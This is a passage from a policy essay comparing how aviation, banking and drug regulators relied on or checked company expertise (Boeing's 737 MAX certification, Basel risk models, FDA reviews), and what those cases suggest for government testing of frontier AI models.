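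## What happened to company expertise in aviation, banking and medicines

Governments have relied on better-informed companies before, and some other industries have decades of experience to compare with AI's three years. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees check much of their own company's work, and bank supervisors let large banks measure their own risks. The US drug regulator, the FDA, made drug companies hand over their evidence and hired people to reanalyse it. Companies in all three industries lost expert authority, but only drug companies lost it mainly because officials had learned to judge the evidence themselves.

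### Boeing and delegated certification

Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new American aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design. The manufacturer knows the design much better than the FAA does, so for more than 50 years the agency has delegated some of the checking to manufacturers' employees. Under the current scheme, which dates from 2005, Boeing pays and supervises the employees who act for the FAA, known as authorized representatives. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety for its own engineers.

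The FAA did not keep to that division on the 737 MAX. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for about 1,500 authorized representatives, or one engineer for every 62. The engineers also had certification work of their own.

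Most importantly, the FAA failed to understand a new piece of flight software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for reviewing MCAS safety documents, but later delegated it to Boeing.

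Boeing's staff knew of possible problems with MCAS that the FAA did not hear about. In a simulator, one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. No rule required Boeing to report the simulator result to the FAA or required the representative to pass on the concerns.

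The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval throughout, but it did not know enough to use that power.

Delegation seems to have weakened the FAA's own skills. A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification at the FAA's request said the agency's engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess Boeing's work because they had been too little involved in it. In February 2017, a month before the approval, FAA staff unions had warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60 per cent, and that later audits were unlikely to catch unsafe designs.

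Loss of skill was only part of the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. More FAA engineers would therefore have helped only if their managers had listened to them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the company's authorized representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

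Defenders of delegation could point out that US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while Boeing and other manufacturers did much of the FAA's checking. The committee thought this success had made both the FAA and Boeing complacent. Both views may be right, because delegation can work well for years on familiar designs, and officials then have little reason to notice that they could no longer judge an unfamiliar one.

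After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA lost credibility along with Boeing. Foreign regulators had normally relied heavily on the FAA's approval of American aircraft, but China, the EU and Canada all grounded the plane before the FAA did so on March 13, 2019, three days after the crash. A testing institute that vouches for an AI model it doesn't fully understand risks its reputation in the same way.

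Congress responded with a bipartisan law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021). The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA must now approve authorized representatives individually, and anyone who interferes with their work can face penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new design feature. The law kept delegation because ending it would have required the FAA to replace most of Boeing's 1,500 representatives.

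The FAA also took back the final check of each finished aircraft before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors did the checks in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume the checks on all aircraft of both types because the two groups had been reaching similar findings, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

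This is a clear example of durable expert authority, since the FAA had its own inspectors' findings and still chose to rely on Boeing's. But the authority is narrow, because checking that a finished aircraft matches an approved design is much more routine than judging whether the design is safe. The FAA's trust may also have been premature. In November 2026 the inspector general opened an audit of how well the agency oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

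### Bank risk models and the capital floor

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The required amount depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards. From the 1990s it let large banks calculate the risk of their trading with their own models, and in 2004 it extended this to ordinary lending.

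Regulators let banks estimate the risk of their own loans because a bank has years of records on its borrowers and can tell a reliable one from an unreliable one better than a general formula can. But a bank also gains from a low estimate, because it can then lend more with the same capital. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models, but they often had no independent estimate to compare with a bank's.

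At the peak of the 2008 financial crisis, many people who relied on banks' reported capital ratios stopped believing them, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017). Their distrust didn't show which banks' models were wrong. The Committee gave banks the same test to find out how far they disagreed.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports the results of the fullest version, in which 17 banks from nine jurisdictions calculated the risk of 42 imaginary portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets. Because every bank had the same portfolios, differences in their answers had to come from their models or from local supervisors' rules. International teams of supervisors also visited six of the banks. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the banks' capital requirements was between 24 and 30 per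 cent of the average.

To see how wide that spread is, suppose the average bank needed £100 million of capital for a portfolio and the standard deviation was £30 million. A bank one standard deviation above the average would need £130 million for the same assets as a bank one standard deviation below, which would need £70 million. When the Committee removed differences in a few basic assumptions, such as how many years of market data a bank used, about a third of the variation in one common risk measure disappeared. The rest came from how each bank calculated the portfolios' past gains and losses.

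The banks' expertise looked better in a test on lending. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes how 32 banks assessed many of the same governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. In the most extreme cases, a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent could have reported anything from 8 to 12 per cent, though most banks fell within a narrower range. The Committee thought a lack of data might explain some of the variation, because the borrowers in the test rarely default.

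The Committee did not try to judge whose models were correct, and it said some diversity was desirable because identical models could make the financial system less stable. It had weakened the banks' claim to expert authority without offering a better estimate of its own. An official who sees 17 experts disagree this much has good reason not to defer to any one of them, even if he or she could not build a model.

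In 2017 the Basel Committee set a minimum for the risk-weighted assets that banks calculate with their own models. Under its *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, the total cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives £100 billion and a bank's model gives £50 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. At a minimum capital requirement of 8 per cent, it then needs £5.8 billion of capital instead of £4 billion. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, models can therefore save a bank at most 27.5 per cent of the capital the formula would require.

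The floor works even if supervisors know much less than the bank, because they only have to apply a formula. But a bank with unusually safe loans has to hold capital as if they were riskier, which gives it a reason to replace them with riskier, more profitable ones. The European Banking Federation, the banks' lobby, opposed the idea in *Finalisation of Basel III without output floors* (2016), before the Committee adopted it. A floor also needs inputs that the companies do not control. In the 2013 tests, one existing floor varied more from bank to bank than the models it was meant to constrain, because banks used their own models to calculate it.

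American regulators have since proposed a different compromise. Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), the largest banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk, so their expertise would count for less in that area than under the international floor. Banks could still use models for trading risk, and the 72.5 per cent floor would not apply, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. *US blows the floors off Basel III* notes that American regulators had fought hard for the floors they were now abandoning. The rules were close to final on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

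A simple rule can therefore reduce banks' authority quickly, but a later government can restore some of it just as quickly. Supervisors who had learned to model the risks themselves would keep that skill after the rule changed, at least for a while.

### Drug trials and the FDA's own reviewers

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety until reports from Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects.

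Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to show that a new drug works, not only that it is safe, and get the FDA's approval before selling it. The FDA also reviewed drugs that companies had started selling since 1938, with help from panels of outside scientists. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, about 30 per cent, ineffective. In those cases, companies had been wrong about their own drugs or at least unable to support their claims.

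Drug companies still know more about their products than regulators do, because they design, run and pay for the trials. But they have to give the FDA the results for individual patients, and its statisticians can rerun the analysis with different assumptions. FDA inspectors also visit trial sites. A legal duty to hand over data doesn't by itself give a regulator the ability to analyse it. The European Medicines Agency long relied mostly on companies' own analyses, and didn't begin a pilot project to analyse data on individual patients until 2022.

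The FDA's drug centre had more than 5,000 staff in the early 2020s, compared with about 200 at UK AISI. Fees from drug companies pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on medicines. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when companies and patients were complaining about slow reviews. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. The fees let it hire many more reviewers, and review times fell sharply.

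Critics worry that the fees make the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. The agency renegotiates the fees and deadlines with the industry every five years. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, deadlines can harm a review even when nobody is trying to please a company.

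Other facts suggest the dependence is limited. A company pays the fee when it applies, so the FDA does not lose the money by rejecting a drug, which it regularly does. A drug company also cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator, whereas an AI developer can choose among testers and, in Britain, can refuse to be tested at all.

The approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, showed the strength and the limits of the system. The manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail, then argued that a fuller analysis of one of them showed a benefit. An FDA statistician examined the data and disagreed. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no and one was uncertain.

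The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that it reduced a protein in the brain that might be linked to the disease. Two House committees later criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen. As at the FAA, managers had set aside the doubts of their own technical staff. But this time the doubts were public, and people outside the agency could act on them. Medicare, which insures older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen dropped it in 2024.

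The FDA has had less power over drugs once they are on sale. By 2000 it had trial results suggesting that Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, carried heart risks. But it could not order a change to the label, so it had to negotiate with Merck, and the label did not carry a warning until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes.

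### Applying the three mechanisms to AI

The three industries differ from AI in how much time officials have, how well they can measure the danger and what happens if they do nothing.

| | Aviation | Banking | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for review | Years for a new aircraft | Continuous supervision | About 10 months for a standard review | Up to 30 days in the US, by agreement |
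| Measurement | Settled for familiar parts, weaker for new software | Good for common losses, poor for rare ones | Randomised trials | Young and changing quickly |
| If officials do nothing | The aircraft cannot carry passengers | The bank must use the standard formula | The company cannot sell the drug | The developer can release the model |

The aviation case is mainly a warning for later, because the FAA gave up some of the expertise it had, while governments are still building theirs in AI. A similar decline could start if UK AISI or CAISI handed most of its testing to private auditors or to the developers, and kept only enough staff to read their reports. Those staff would do less testing each year and become worse at spotting a weak test. Because AI methods change faster than aircraft design, their knowledge would probably become outdated much sooner than that of the FAA's engineers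 did.

The FAA's shared checks with Boeing suggest a safer way to delegate. An institute and a developer could run the same tests for a period without seeing each other's results. If the results consistently matched, the institute could leave that kind of test to the developer and repeat only a random sample. This would suit routine tests, such as capture-the-flag challenges, better than tests for a new hazard, where the two have no record of agreement.

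Governments could also copy the Basel Committee's test without knowing as much as the developers. They could give several companies the same open-weight model and ask each to estimate how much it would help a novice trying to make a pathogen. If the answers varied as widely as the banks' did, ministers would have reason to doubt any one company's estimate of its own model. If the companies agreed, their estimates would deserve more trust, though they could all be making the same mistake. The comparison would be less informative than in banking because there are so few frontier developers.

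A simple floor is harder to design for AI. Bank supervisors can add up a bank's loans. The most obvious thing to count in AI is the computing power used in training, and the EU already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models every year. Rules about use may last longer. A government could forbid any AI agent to operate a power station's controls without human approval, however safe the developer says it is, and the decision to require approval would then depend less on the developer's expertise.

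The drug-regulation model fits AI least well on measurement. A randomised trial can show whether patients who took a drug lived longer, and the drug stays the same afterwards. An AI model's abilities vary with the tools people give it, and tests of them soon go out of date. It also isn't always clear which evidence a developer should hand over. Officials who received all of a developer's records would need AI tools just to find the relevant ones. New disclosure laws will produce much less material, but they don't yet specify what a convincing safety case would contain.

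The most useful feature of drug approval may be that it puts the burden of proof on the company. When UK AISI finds no dangerous ability in an AI model today, some doubt remains, but the developer can still release the model. Under a similar approval system, that doubt would count against the developer, which would have to provide better evidence and so would have a strong reason to explain its training methods.

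A regulator needs more than the power to withhold approval, since the FAA had that power and still approved the 737 MAX. Copying the FDA's timetable would also slow AI down a great deal. A ten-month review of Mythos Preview that began when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 would have lasted until February 2027, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 by September. But AI moves this fast partly because no such approval system exists. Drug companies wait for the FDA because they have no choice, and AI developers would have to do the same.

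AI developers would have to wait for approval only where the law applied. The FDA can keep an unapproved foreign drug out of American pharmacies, but anyone can download an open-weight model from China. An approval system in the US or Britain would therefore give officials much more influence over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind than over Z.ai or Moonshot AI. The American companies would use this difference as an argument against the system.
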